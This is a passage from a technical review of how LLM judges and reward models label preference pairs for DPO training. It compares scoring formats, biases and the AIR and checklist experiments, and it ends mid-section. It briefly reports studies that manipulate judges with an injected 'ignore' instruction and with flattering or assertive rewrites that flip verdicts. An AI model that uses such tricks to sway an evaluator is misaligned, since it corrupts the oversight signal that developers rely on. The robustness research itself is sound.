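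The gains were largest on RewardBench's reasoning pairs (maths solutions and computer code), at 7.7 points for GPT-4o and 17.1 for Llama. On the safety pairs they were only 1.2 and 2.6. Since preference training mostly targets tasks other than maths and code, the RewardBench average may overstate the weighted score's benefit. MT-Bench's human votes are closer to those tasks, and the gains there were 2.7 and 9.6 points.

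Yasunaga, Shamis and colleagues (2024) had already made a case for weighting in *ALMA*. They wanted to align a Llama 3 model with very few human labels, using the model itself as the judge. The judge had to find the best of 200 responses to each prompt, and whole-number scores from 0 to 10 could leave many responses tied at 9. Weighting turns such scores into values like 9.21. In a judge fine-tuned on about 4,000 human ratings, it raised accuracy on RewardBench from 66.9% to 84.6%. They noted that averaging several sampled scores would also work but takes more computation.

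This gain of almost 18 points is much larger than those in the table, perhaps partly because of how ties were treated. If Wang and colleagues had counted ties as errors, Llama's greedy accuracy would have been about 55% instead of 72%, and weighting would have seemed to add about 25 points. Yasunaga and colleagues then trained models with the improved judge, but they compared the two readings only by the judge's accuracy.

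Wang and colleagues also tried a cautious version of the weighted score, which subtracts a penalty when the judge gives some probability to much lower scores. A response that the judge sometimes rates 7 and sometimes 3 therefore falls further below one that it always rates 6. This version reached 88.4% with GPT-4o and 79.9% with Llama, which is 0.4 and 0.6 points better than plain weighting. The differences are small, but they don't support treating a judge's occasional low scores as noise.

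### Why explanations can hurt

Pointwise labels were often less accurate when the judge wrote an explanation before giving a score. In the two scoring formats, weighted scores were more accurate without an explanation in 30 of 40 cases. Llama's pointwise accuracy on RewardBench was 72.7% with an explanation and 79.3% without.

The likely reason is that writing an explanation commits the judge to one conclusion. Before it writes anything, its probabilities cover the various conclusions it might reach. Suppose 40% of its possible explanations would mention a doubtful step and lead to a score of 4, while the rest would lead to a 7. Once the judge has written one of these explanations, the score follows from that text, and its probabilities no longer reflect the 40% chance of a 4. Wang and colleagues measured this narrowing. On the scale from 1 to 9, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's pointwise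 scores on RewardBench averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one.

If this account is right, dropping the explanation should help the weighted score more than the greedy one, since only the weighted score uses the spread. Averaged over the four judges, dropping it raised pointwise accuracy on RewardBench by 6.5 points with weighting and by 1.4 with greedy decoding. A developer could instead restore the spread by sampling many explanations and averaging the resulting scores, but Yasunaga and colleagues rejected this because it takes too much computation.

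In pairwise choice, however, the small judges did better with the explanation, which raised weighted accuracy on RewardBench from 48.8% to 69.7% for Prometheus-2-7B and from 68.6% to 74.2% for Llama. Wang and colleagues suggest that comparing two responses is a harder task, so reasoning helps a weak judge more than the lost spread hurts it. GPT-4o did better without the explanation on RewardBench (90.5% against 88.6%) and slightly worse without it on MT-Bench.

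These results come from short explanations and a single prompt per format. The judges are also old, and the researchers didn't test judges that reason at length or draft their own answer first. The finding is a good reason to test whether explanations help before paying for them, but it is weak evidence for a general rule against reasoning.

### Scales and favourite numbers

A finer scale does not necessarily reduce ties. When Wang and colleagues replaced the scale from 1 to 9 with one from 1 to 99, GPT-4o's greedy scores tied on 20% of pairs, up from 17%. Models tend to give round numbers, so the judge used few of the finer scale's steps. When GPT-4o wrote an explanation first, it gave each multiple of 5 an average probability of 0.036 and each number next to one only 0.002.

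Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found the same thing with a newer judge, GPT-5. When it scored responses from 0 to 100 at temperature zero, it gave only about 20 different scores, and about two thirds of the comparisons between similar candidates were ties.

The numbering of a rating scale can also affect how well a model's ratings agree with human ones. In *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fujinuma (2025) had models rate the coherence of news summaries on a five-point scale, numbered in four different ways. A judge that used the scale correctly would agree with human ratings equally well under all four numberings. The table gives the rank correlation with human ratings for scores from greedy decoding.

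| Judge | 0–4 | 1–5 | 2–6 | 3–7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.384 | 0.309 | 0.257 | 0.426 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.245 | 0.370 | 0.355 | 0.349 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.452 | 0.468 | 0.313 | 0.336 |

The cause seems to be a bias toward particular digits. On the scale from 2 to 6, the Llama models mostly answered 4, the middle of the scale, while the smaller Qwen models mostly answered 2, the bottom. Related models share these biases, so Fujinuma subtracted a weighted copy of a small model's log-probabilities from those of a larger one. For Qwen2.5-14B, this raised the average correlation over the four ranges from 0.392 to 0.438.

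An annotator's bias towards one digit matters less for preference pairs than for ratings, because it pulls the scores of both responses towards the same number. This should mostly cause ties with greedy scores and shrink the margins with weighted scores. A developer would notice the smaller margins only when filtering pairs by a fixed minimum margin.

Liu, James and colleagues (2026) tested five scoring ranges in *JudgeMoE*, from 1–3 up to 1–100, with several small judges on tasks such as summarisation, dialogue and translation. Each range was the best for at least one combination of judge and dataset, so there is no single best range to recommend. Weighted scores, which they call soft scores, beat greedy ones in most runs. They also trained a small model to combine the outputs of six judges. Its average correlation with human ratings was 0.263 when given greedy scores alone, 0.310 with weighted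 scores alone and 0.367 with both.

In the same experiments, the six judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.78, so a panel may add little to a single judge. At that correlation, averaging all six judges lowers the standard deviation of the error by only about 10%, compared with 59% if their errors were independent. The true correlation is probably somewhat lower, because Liu and colleagues measured every judge's error against the same human ratings, and any noise in those ratings counts as an error that all six judges share.

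Correlations like these are also an imperfect guide to how well a judge labels preferences, because they pool responses to different prompts. A judge can get a high correlation by recognising which prompts tend to get poor answers, which doesn't help with DPO because DPO only compares responses to the same prompt. Landesberg found that, on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. The accuracies on RewardBench and MT-Bench avoid this problem, since both responses in each test pair answer the same prompt.

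### Position bias

Running each pairwise comparison in both orders guards against position bias, but the developer must then combine two results that may disagree. The method of combining them can matter more than anything else about the prompt.

Suppose a judge gives response A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first, and 40% when A comes second. If each order is counted as a win for the likelier response, A and B win once each and the result is a tie. Averaging the two probabilities gives A 65%, so A wins. The judge favours whichever response comes first, but more strongly when that response is A (90%) than when it is B (60%), and averaging keeps this difference.

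Wang and colleagues compared the two procedures with Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, having it choose A, B or tie and give an explanation. Merging the verdicts gave an accuracy of 56.7% on RewardBench, little better than guessing, while merging the probabilities first gave 73.1%. GPT-4o's judgements depend less on the order of the responses, and its accuracy rose only from 88.1% to 88.4%. Explanations made the worst cases of position bias more common with both judges, presumably because a judge gives a response a probability near 1 once its explanation has favoured that response.

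A developer may still prefer the strict rule, under which a response wins only if it wins in both orders. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested pairwise judgments of how relevant passages are to a search query. Most mistakes came from verdicts that changed with the order, and judges rarely made the same wrong choice in both orders. When ties were left out, every judge was right more than 85% of the time. The strict rule therefore gives more accurate labels but fewer of them than averaging probabilities, which labels nearly every pair.

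A judge that compares responses in pairs can also contradict itself, preferring A to B and B to C but C to A. Wang and colleagues found such contradictions in 23% of sets of three MT-Bench responses when they merged Llama's verdicts and in 4% when they merged its probabilities (both with explanations). For GPT-4o the figures were 2.6% and 0.7%. Pointwise scores can't contradict each other this way, because one number per response always gives a consistent ranking. These contradictions affect DPO only if the developer uses several pairs per prompt.

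When a model judges several responses in one prompt, its preference between two of them can depend on the others. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 models rank three UltraFeedback responses at a time, then replaced one response and checked the order of the remaining two. That order reversed in 7% of cases for the 70-billion-parameter model and 11% for the 8-billion one when the replaced response was in last place, and in 14% and 17% when it was in first place. The aspect scores in UltraFeedback may contain some of this noise because they came from prompts with four responses each, although the judge was GPT-4, which gave scores instead of a ranking.

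### Irrelevant style

Swapping the order of the responses doesn't help when the judge is biased toward something in the response itself. The main experiment by Tripathi and colleagues tests whether pairwise comparison strengthens this bias. They used four open models as judges, two with 3 billion parameters and two with about 70 billion, and ran every comparison in both orders. The pointwise scores, which they call absolute scores, ranged from 1 to 7.

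In one part of the experiment, they took pairs of MT-Bench answers and recorded which answer each judge preferred. They then told another model to make the losing answer more assertive, more long-winded or more flattering, without changing the facts or correcting mistakes. They counted a flip if the judge then preferred the rewritten answer. Pairwise judgments flipped in about 35% of cases and absolute scores in about 9%. The three styles had nearly the same effect, and the large judges were no more resistant than the small ones.

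We can't tell from this design whether the flips were mistakes. MT-Bench has no rule that tone is irrelevant, and a reader might reasonably prefer a weak model's answer after a much stronger model has polished it. The experiment also had no neutral rewrite for comparison, so some of the 35% may be verdicts that any small change in wording would have overturned.

The other part of the experiment addresses the first objection, using 400 prompts that each combine a question with formatting instructions that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs and including certain keywords. The judges had to assess only the formatting. Tripathi and colleagues compared responses that followed every instruction with restyled versions that also did, so the correct verdict was always a tie. Absolute scores tied in 85–93% of cases, depending on the judge. Pairwise choices tied in only 2–7%,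 although the prompt offered a tie, and the judges often picked the restyled version.

### Robust or insensitive

An absolute scale with seven steps could pass this test just because it is coarse. Steps that large can hide small real differences as well as small disturbances.

The way ties were counted makes this worry more serious. Tripathi and colleagues define a tie as two identical scores, but they report computing absolute scores as probability-weighted averages, which are almost never identical for two different texts. A tie rate of 85–93% is plausible only if they rounded the averages or counted ties using the most likely digit, and they state no rule for either. Suppose the plain response gets a 7 with probability 0.90 and a 6 otherwise, and the assertive version gets a 7 with probability 0.95 and a 6 otherwise. Their weighted scores, 6.90 and 6.95, tie when rounded to the nearest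 whole number, but a developer who builds DPO pairs from the unrounded scores would label the assertive version the winner.

Rounding could also lower the 9% flip rate on MT-Bench. A restyled answer that moves from a clear loss to a tie has benefited from its style, but it doesn't count as a flip.

Some evidence suggests that coarseness isn't the whole explanation. Tripathi and colleagues also made responses that broke one, two or three of the formatting instructions, and compared them with responses that broke none. Without restyling, pairwise comparisons and absolute scores both usually identified the better response. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, pairwise accuracy fell sharply, especially when that response broke only one or two instructions, while the accuracy of absolute scores hardly changed. If the absolute scale were merely insensitive, it would have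 missed the broken instructions too. However, a broken instruction is an unusually clear fault, and many real preference pairs contain no fault so clear.

Wang and colleagues did not round their weighted scores, so their results allow another check. In many pairs from Chat Hard, a part of RewardBench, the worse response looks more polished. The table shows weighted accuracy on these pairs without explanations, in per cent.

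| Judge | Pointwise | Pairwise scoring | Pairwise choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79.8 | 70.8 | 79.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.8 | 45.0 | 44.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 49.1 | 39.3 | 36.3 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 54.4 | 43.0 | 50.7 |

Pairwise scoring does 9 to 14 points worse than pointwise scoring with every judge, and with the small judges it falls below the 50% expected from random guessing. Ties can't explain this. Seeing a polished response beside a plainer one seems to mislead these judges, although GPT-4o largely avoids this problem when it only has to choose between them. However, Wang and colleagues mention earlier research that found pointwise scoring easier to fool with text written to raise the score.

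However, coarse scores do hide real differences that the annotator can often detect. Landesberg had GPT-5 judge 7,000 pairs of responses in both formats. Its whole-number pointwise scores tied on 59.8% of the pairs, and its pairwise choices tied on 3.9%. In 3,662 of the pairs with tied scores, the reference scores favoured one response, and GPT-5's pairwise choice agreed with them 78.5% of the time. Agreement was 66% where the reference scores were closest and 94% where they were furthest apart. The overall numbers are somewhat flattering, because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful response. Landesberg also didn't try weighted scores, which might have broken many of the ties without any pairwise comparison.

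*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes the same compression in judges' ratings of single responses from the Tülu preference dataset, where the scores bunched near the top of the scale. Two of the judges agreed with GPT-4's preferences in 92.6% and 85.9% of cases when ties counted as agreement, and in far fewer when they didn't.

An annotator forced to choose between two responses of about equal quality has little basis for the choice. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two small OpenAI models scored each response separately on a ten-point scale, and the scores within a pair differed on average by 0.19 for one model and 0.36 for the other. When the models had to pick a winner instead, many questions with nearly equal scores got a different winner on a repeat comparison.

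A tie is therefore a fault when one response is clearly better, because it discards a usable label. When the two are equally good, a tie keeps the pair out of the training data, while a forced choice adds a label based on chance or, worse for DPO, on style.

### From accuracy to training data

Benchmark accuracy combines things that have different effects on DPO. GPT-4o's pointwise results on RewardBench correspond roughly to the following outcome for 1,000 pairs.

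| Reading | Right | Wrong | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 755 | 75 | 170 |
| Weighted | 880 | 120 | 0 |

The weighted score has the higher accuracy, 88% against 84%. But a DPO dataset leaves out ties, and among the remaining pairs greedy scores have the lower error rate, 9% against 12%. The developer is therefore choosing between 830 cleaner pairs and 1,000 noisier ones. Setting a minimum margin for the weighted scores could produce a dataset between these two in size and error rate. The weighted score comes out ahead on the benchmark because each tie counts as half a point, but the DPO loss has no equivalent rule.

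The test pairs also differ from training pairs. RewardBench contains pairs with a manually verified winner, and nearly half of them come from maths and code. Wang and colleagues removed the MT-Bench pairs on which people disagreed. A developer who samples several responses from one model will get many pairs that are much closer in quality. On such pairs, judges tie more often, make more mistakes and are more easily swayed by style. An accuracy of 88% on a benchmark therefore doesn't imply that 12% of the labels in a training dataset are wrong, and the ranking of two formats could change.

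Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not examine how their choices affect models trained on the labels. Training runs are needed to determine whether 170 extra pairs, with more than a quarter of their labels wrong, help or harm a model. He and colleagues tested this directly by training models with DPO on greedy and on averaged scores.

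## The AIR experiment: changing only the annotation

In the *AIR* experiments, He and colleagues labelled one collection of prompts and responses in several ways and trained a separate model with DPO on each set of labels. They compared the resulting models to evaluate three ways of reading a judge's score, six judge prompts and two kinds of annotator.

### How the experiments worked

The starting model was Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model with instruction fine-tuning but no preference training. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots. Seventeen open models, including the starting model, generated the responses, so the data mixed on-policy and off-policy responses. In the annotation experiments, the judge (Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in the main runs) scored four responses per prompt from 0 to 9. The researchers then sampled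 30,000 pairs from each set of labels and trained for one epoch with plain DPO, using the same settings each time ($\beta = 0.1$ and 16 pairs per update).

The researchers tested the trained models on six benchmarks: MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2, WildBench, LiveBench and the Eurus suite. The Eurus suite combines coding, maths, reasoning and instruction-following tests (including IFEval), mostly graded by running code or matching answers. The researchers multiplied MT-Bench scores by ten to put every benchmark on a 100-point scale, then averaged the scores.

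The tables that compare judge prompts omit AlpacaEval 2, so their averages cover five benchmarks and lack its correction for length. If one set of labels taught the model to write longer answers, that alone could raise its scores on MT-Bench, WildBench and Arena-Hard.

Every training set had the same number of pairs, but not necessarily the same pairs, because different labelling methods tie on different pairs. The experiments can therefore change both the labels on shared pairs and which pairs the model trains on.

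### Greedy scores against averages

With a pointwise prompt, He and colleagues compared greedy scores, averages of five runs at temperature 1.0, and probability-weighted scores. The model trained on greedy scores did best, scoring on average 1.9 points higher than the model trained on five-run averages and 1.4 points higher than the one trained on probability-weighted scores. In most of the accuracy tests by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, weighted scores beat greedy ones.

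The researchers suggest that greedy decoding is more consistent, because it avoids the noise of random sampling and "tokenization artifacts" in the weighted score. Sampling noise can explain why five-run averages did half a point worse than the weighted scores they estimate, but not why weighted scores did worse than greedy ones, because computing a weighted score involves no sampling. Tokenisation is not an obvious cause either, since a score from 0 to 9 is a single digit and normally a single token. A greedy judge can also be consistent without being accurate, because it will repeat the same mistake every time.

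Ties may be a better explanation. The judge used a narrow part of its scale. Of the 17 response models, 15 had average scores between 6.1 and 7.2, and the most common margins between two responses were 0 and 1. With greedy scores, all pairs with a margin of 0 are dropped. Weighted scores almost never tie, so the same pairs stay in the pool with very small margins. Because the training set has a fixed size, these pairs replace clearer ones.

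Suppose four responses get greedy scores of 8, 7, 7 and 7, and weighted scores of 7.9, 7.3, 7.1 and 6.8. The greedy scores give three pairs, all with the best response as the chosen one. The weighted scores give six pairs, and in three of them the chosen response is one that got a greedy score of 7. The average weighted score of the chosen responses falls from 7.9 to about 7.6.

Even a small fall could matter. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues from theory and experiments that DPO depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses, and much less on the quality of the rejected ones. *AIR* also found that pairs scored one point apart trained a worse model than pairs two or three points apart. Greedy scores may therefore help by acting as a crude filter, even if they measure quality less accurately.

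If so, the result doesn't show that weighted scores are worse in general, because close pairs displace clear ones only when the dataset size is fixed. For a developer with few prompts, weighted scores would add close pairs to the clear ones. *AIR* tested neither this case nor weighted scores with a minimum margin, which would remove most of the close pairs. Such a filter might eliminate most of the gap, since Wang and colleagues found the two readings almost equally accurate on pairs without a greedy tie.

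### One response or two

The six judge prompts differ in how many responses they contain, whether they include guidelines, and whether they require an explanation. For the five pairwise prompts, the researchers ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the scores. They repeated the experiment twice, once with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge and once with prompts from UltraFeedback instead of ShareGPT. The table shows each trained model's average benchmark score.

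| Judge prompt | What the judge does | Main run | Qwen judge | UltraFeedback prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-Basic | Scores one response | 43.45 | 43.42 | 42.66 |
| Pair-Basic | Scores two responses | 41.47 | 41.27 | 41.34 |
| Pair-Guided | Scores two, with a short guide to the scale | 41.30 | 41.79 | 41.35 |
| Pair-Explained | Lists strengths and weaknesses, then scores two | 41.75 | 41.90 | 40.74 |
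| Pair-Guided-Explained | Does the same, with the guide | 41.23 | 41.04 | 41.93 |
| Pair-Guided-Explained-Fine-Grained | Answers a checklist for each response, then scores two | 40.33 | 40.81 | 40.51 |
| No preference training | | 34.03 | 34.03 | 34.03 |

Single-Basic, the only pointwise prompt, came first in every run. It led the best pairwise prompt by 1.7 points in the main run, 1.5 with the Qwen judge and 0.7 with UltraFeedback prompts. In the main run it had the highest score on each of the five benchmarks, but in the repeats Pair-Explained matched it on MT-Bench with the Qwen judge, and Pair-Guided-Explained beat it on WildBench with UltraFeedback prompts (27.43 against 27.17).

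Three averages in the table differ from those that He and colleagues printed, because the printed ones don't match the benchmark scores beside them. The largest error is for Pair-Guided-Explained with the Qwen judge, printed as 40.04 when its five scores average 41.04. With this corrected, the checklist prompt no longer ranks above Pair-Guided-Explained in that run and comes last in all three runs. The other two errors are in the averages for Pair-Basic and Pair-Guided with UltraFeedback prompts, printed as 41.70 and 41.19.

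Training on any of these labels improved the model much more than switching between them did. In the main run, Pair-Basic labels raised the average by 7.4 points, and switching to Single-Basic added another 2.0. Even the checklist labels raised it by 6.3 points. Single-Basic also needed fewer judge calls, since scoring every pair in both orders takes three times as many.

### The role of chance

He and colleagues report only one trained model per condition, with no repeats under different random seeds. In the main run, almost half of Single-Basic's lead over Pair-Basic comes from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions.

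The repeats help here, as does a fourth comparison, from a later experiment on a smaller dataset of 14,000 pairs. In that experiment the researchers combined all their recommendations, starting with the switch from Pair-Basic to Single-Basic. The table gives Single-Basic's lead over Pair-Basic in all four comparisons, with MT-Bench on the 100-point scale.

| Benchmark | Main run | Qwen judge | UltraFeedback prompts | 14,000 pairs |
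|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 4.7 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 3.2 |
| WildBench | 1.31 | 0.61 | 2.58 | 0.82 |
| Eurus suite | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| LiveBench | 1.6 | 4.7 | 1.9 | 0.3 |
| Arena-Hard | 1.9 | 4.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Average | 1.98 | 2.15 | 1.33 | 1.78 |

All 20 differences favour Single-Basic. MT-Bench contributes little to the lead in two of the four comparisons, so the overall result doesn't depend on its 80 questions. But the 20 differences are far from independent, because each column compares only two trained models. A Single-Basic model that turned out well by chance would probably lead on several benchmarks at once.

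The pairwise prompts give a rough idea of how much chance might affect the results. Adding an explanation to Pair-Basic changed the average by +0.28, +0.63 and −0.60 points in the three runs. Adding one to Pair-Guided changed it by −0.07, −0.74 and +0.58. The signs are evenly split, so if explanations make no real difference, two models typically differ by roughly half a point by chance. Leads of 1.3 to 2.2 points are well outside that range. The 0.7-point lead over the best pairwise prompt is not, but that comparison is biased against Single-Basic because the highest of five noisy results is likely to have been raised by chance.

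Scores on single benchmarks are much less stable than the average. Replacing the Llama judge with Qwen left the Single-Basic average almost unchanged, but MT-Bench fell by 3.9 points and Arena-Hard rose by 3.4. On Arena-Hard, a win rate of about 33% over 500 prompts has a standard error of around 2 points, so even a 4-point lead is weak evidence on its own.

The format effect is therefore probably real for this starting model and these judges, but less certain for others. Every run trained the same 8-billion-parameter model, and both judges are open models from 2024 that wrote at most a short explanation before scoring. Newer judges that reason at length could behave differently.

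### Why the pairwise prompts did worse

The researchers attribute the weaker pairwise results to "context overload", meaning that two responses are too much for the judge to handle at once, but this explanation is doubtful. Most of the response models averaged between 260 and 600 tokens per response, so two responses are a short text for a model like Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. If overload were the cause, a heavier task should also make the results worse, but asking for a written comparison of both responses had no consistent effect.

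AIR also concludes that simple prompts work better than complex ones because they draw on the judge's own sense of quality, but its results only partly support this. Among the pairwise prompts, guidelines and explanations made little difference, and only the checklist did consistently worse. The largest and most consistent difference was between Single-Basic and Pair-Basic, which are about equally simple. Single-Basic's advantage seems to come from showing the judge one response at a time, or from something that accompanies it.

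The two methods also differ in how scores become pairs. Single-Basic scores are whole numbers, so two responses either tie or differ by at least one point. Pairwise scores are averages over two orders, so they can differ by half a point. If the judge gives two responses 7 and 7 in one order and 7 and 6 in the other, the averages are 7 and 6.5, and the pair can enter the dataset even though the judge scored the responses equally in one order. He and colleagues mention no minimum margin for this experiment, so the pairwise datasets may have contained more close pairs, a problem that may also have hurt the weighted scores.

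Another possibility is that the pairwise labels contain a systematic bias. He and colleagues describe the labels from their different prompts as highly consistent, so few labels differ. Random errors in a small share of labels do little harm to DPO, so if these few labels explain the two-point gap, they probably follow a pattern. Tripathi and colleagues found that an assertive or long-winded style sways pairwise judgments more easily, which would be such a pattern.

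LiveBench offers some support for the idea that pairwise labels reward style over correctness, because it grades against fixed answers and gives no credit for style. The untrained model scored 24.3. Of the 15 models trained on pairwise labels in the three full runs, 13 scored lower, including all five with the Qwen judge. The three Single-Basic models, trained on pointwise labels, scored between 25.4 and 26.5. Training on pairwise labels seems to have lowered the model's accuracy on this test, while training on pointwise labels raised it. But the Eurus suite also checks answers mechanically, and all the pairwise models scored higher than the untrained model on it and came within about two points of Single-Basic. If pairwise labels simply rewarded style over correctness, the gap on Eurus should have been larger.

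Relabelling the same set of pairs in every format would separate these explanations, because any remaining difference between the models would have to come from the labels.

### Formats the experiment left out

In all five pairwise prompts, the judge scores each response instead of simply choosing the better one. Prompts that ask for a choice are common, and Lambert uses one to introduce generative judges. The difference may be important, because Wang and colleagues found GPT-4o much less accurate on the Chat Hard pairs with pairwise scoring than with pairwise choice, which did about as well as pointwise scoring. *AIR*'s result is therefore evidence against scoring two responses together, but it is little evidence about pairwise choice. The smaller judges in Wang's tests did badly with both pairwise formats, so it is hard to guess how a 70-billion-parameter judge would have done with pairwise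 choice.

The experiment also has only one pointwise prompt, Single-Basic. The guide to the scale, explanations and checklists appear only in pairwise prompts. The guide, which describes a response scoring 8 or 9 as exceptional and one scoring 4 or 5 as adequate with notable gaps, would probably be most useful in pointwise scoring, where the judge has no second response for comparison. A pointwise prompt with guidelines could be better or worse than Single-Basic, but *AIR* did not test one.

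The checklist result also has narrower limits. A much smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions for each prompt. The judge answered them for both responses and based each score on the number of yes answers. For a request to summarise a marketing book in bullet points, one question asked whether the summary was clear and another whether the bullet points were concise and easy to understand. Two competent responses can easily pass questions like these, which leaves the judge little basis for choosing between them.

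That fits the researchers' explanation that flaws in the checklists restricted the judge. Compared with Pair-Guided-Explained, the checklist lowered the average by 0.9 points in the main run, 0.2 with the Qwen judge and 1.4 with UltraFeedback prompts. This is reasonable evidence against using cheap automatic checklists in a pairwise prompt. Checklists might do better if they came from a stronger model or were applied to one response at a time.

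### The judge against a reward model

The third comparison replaced the generative judge with a classifier reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, which Skywork trained on about 80,000 public preference pairs. In October 2024 the classifier ranked first on RewardBench with 94.3, while the judge, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, ranked 40th with 84.0. The model trained on the judge's labels still scored higher on every benchmark, by 1.4 points on average. The AIR paper concludes that RewardBench may undervalue generative judges, and that a model that predicts text may capture overall quality better than one that outputs a number.

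The mismatch with RewardBench may partly reflect differences in how it and *AIR* test annotators. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of responses with a clear, verified winner. A classifier scores the two responses separately, but a generative judge sees both and picks one. The judge's 84.0 therefore measures pairwise choice, while the judge in *AIR* scored responses one at a time. RewardBench also gives a quarter of its weight to safety, mostly whether the annotator prefers refusals to harmful answers and helpful answers to needless refusals, which none of *AIR*'s benchmarks focuses on. Much of a classifier's lead on RewardBench could come from areas that *AIR* didn't measure.

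Other studies, which used reinforcement learning instead of DPO, also found that accuracy on such benchmarks poorly predicts how well the trained model performs. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained the same Tulu starting model with 17 different reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in the results, while accuracy on the paper's own cultural benchmark explained over 60%. *R-Align* (2026) reports a similarly weak link between accuracy and results for generative judges. A score that also took the judge's reasoning into account predicted the results far better, with a correlation of 0.95 on one benchmark.

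The comparison may have put the classifier at a disadvantage, so it remains unclear whether generative judges are better annotators than classifiers. According to He and colleagues, both models scored the responses "using the point-wise scoring prompt template". That template is a set of instructions for a judge, ending with a request for a digit from 0 to 9. A classifier doesn't need these instructions. Skywork's sample code gives the model only the user's prompt and the assistant's reply, and *LegalRewardBench* (2026) describes this as the usual practice for classifiers. If the researchers put the response inside the template, the classifier received a kind of input it had not been trained on. However, the quoted description may just be loosely worded, and only the judge may have received the template.

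The possible loss of accuracy is hard to estimate, but tests of the same classifier show that it is sensitive to its input. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered RewardBench items in ways that should leave the better response unchanged. Putting quotation marks around the prompt and the responses lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 79% to 77%, but placing the chosen response before the prompt, with an instruction to ignore it, lowered accuracy to 64%. Paraphrasing lowered it from 83% to 68% on the items where it applied. The generative judges in the study could be sensitive to these changes too. With the text to ignore, one judge with 70 billion parameters fell from 95% to 81%, though another of the same size fell only from 92% to 87%. Paraphrasing lowered the first judge's accuracy from 92% to 82%. In *AIR*, however, the generative judge received a prompt written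 for it, while the classifier may not have.

A software bug may also have affected these figures. Based on Skywork's published section scores, this classifier should get about 95% of RewardBench pairs right, but Wu and colleagues measured 79% before changing anything. They average the results differently from RewardBench, but that can't account for so large a gap. Skywork warns that one common software setting for the model's attention layers can cause bugs that "significantly degrade performance" in the 27-billion-parameter version. If this happened in *reWordBench*, the drops above may not describe the classifier when it runs properly. The same setting could also have affected *AIR*, which doesn't specify the one it used.

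Even with a correct set-up, ties would make the comparison uneven. A classifier almost never gives two responses the same score, so its training set can include close pairs that greedy scoring drops. The model trained on the classifier's labels scored 1.4 points lower than the one trained on the judge's greedy scores. The gap was the same when the researchers used the same judge but read its scores as probability-weighted averages. Both comparisons probably used the same greedy-trained model. If so, the classifier and the weighted scores produced about equally good models, and the advantage may come from whole-number scores rather than from generative judges. One lucky training run could also have inflated both gaps. The researchers repeated neither comparison with another judge or another set of prompts.

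The choice of classifier may matter as well. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) found that in reinforcement learning, results can be considerably worse when the reward model comes from a different family than the model being trained. *AIR*'s classifier comes from Google's Gemma family, while its judge and starting model are both Llama models. The *RewardBench 2* finding may not apply to DPO, where the annotator labels a fixed set of responses and the model cannot exploit the annotator's weaknesses during training.

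Better classifiers have also appeared since. On the harder tests that Malik and colleagues designed, the *AIR* classifier scored 75.3, while a later Skywork model with 8 billion parameters, built on Llama 3.1, scored 84.1. The Skywork model would suit a repeat of the experiment because it belongs to the same family as the starting model. *AIR* shows that a lower RewardBench score need not mean worse DPO labels. But it is weak evidence that judges are generally better than classifiers, and a separate DPO experiment with checklists found the opposite.

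## The checklist experiment: reward models, a plain judge and written criteria

In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment much like the one in *AIR* but got different results. They labelled responses to one collection of prompts in five ways and trained a model with DPO on each set of labels. Two of the methods used classifier reward models. The other three used the same generative judge with different instructions, one of which included a checklist of yes-or-no questions specific to each prompt. In *AIR*, a judge's labels trained a better model than a classifier's, and detailed criteria made the trained model worse. In this experiment, the classifiers mostly did better than the judge without a checklist, and checklists gave the best results overall.

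### The set-up

The starting model was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a finished chat model from Alibaba. It wrote two responses to each prompt from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and chatbots, so every pair was on-policy. The researchers sampled at temperature 1.3, which makes responses more varied but also turns some of them into gibberish.

The five labelling methods were:

- Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a classifier that *AIR* also used, in its v0.2 version
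- ArmoRM, a classifier with 8 billion parameters
- UltraFeedback-style scoring, in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct takes GPT-4's place and the mean of the four aspect ratings is the score
- a plain judge, in which the same Qwen model gives each response an overall score from 0 to 100, and the mean of 25 sampled scores counts
- checklists, in which the same Qwen model scores each response on every item of a checklist

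For the checklists, the researchers kept only the 40% of pairs whose responses differed most on at least one item. For the classifiers, they kept the 40% with the largest difference in reward. They describe the plain judge as working like the checklist judge without the checklist, so it presumably had a similar filter. With 130,000 prompts, this leaves about 52,000 pairs, though the selected pairs differ between annotators. They trained for two epochs with the same settings, except that the UltraFeedback-style run ended at a lower learning rate, which they found worked slightly better for it.

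Viswanathan and colleagues call their method Reinforcement Learning from Checklist Feedback, but the training is ordinary DPO.

### How a checklist becomes a score

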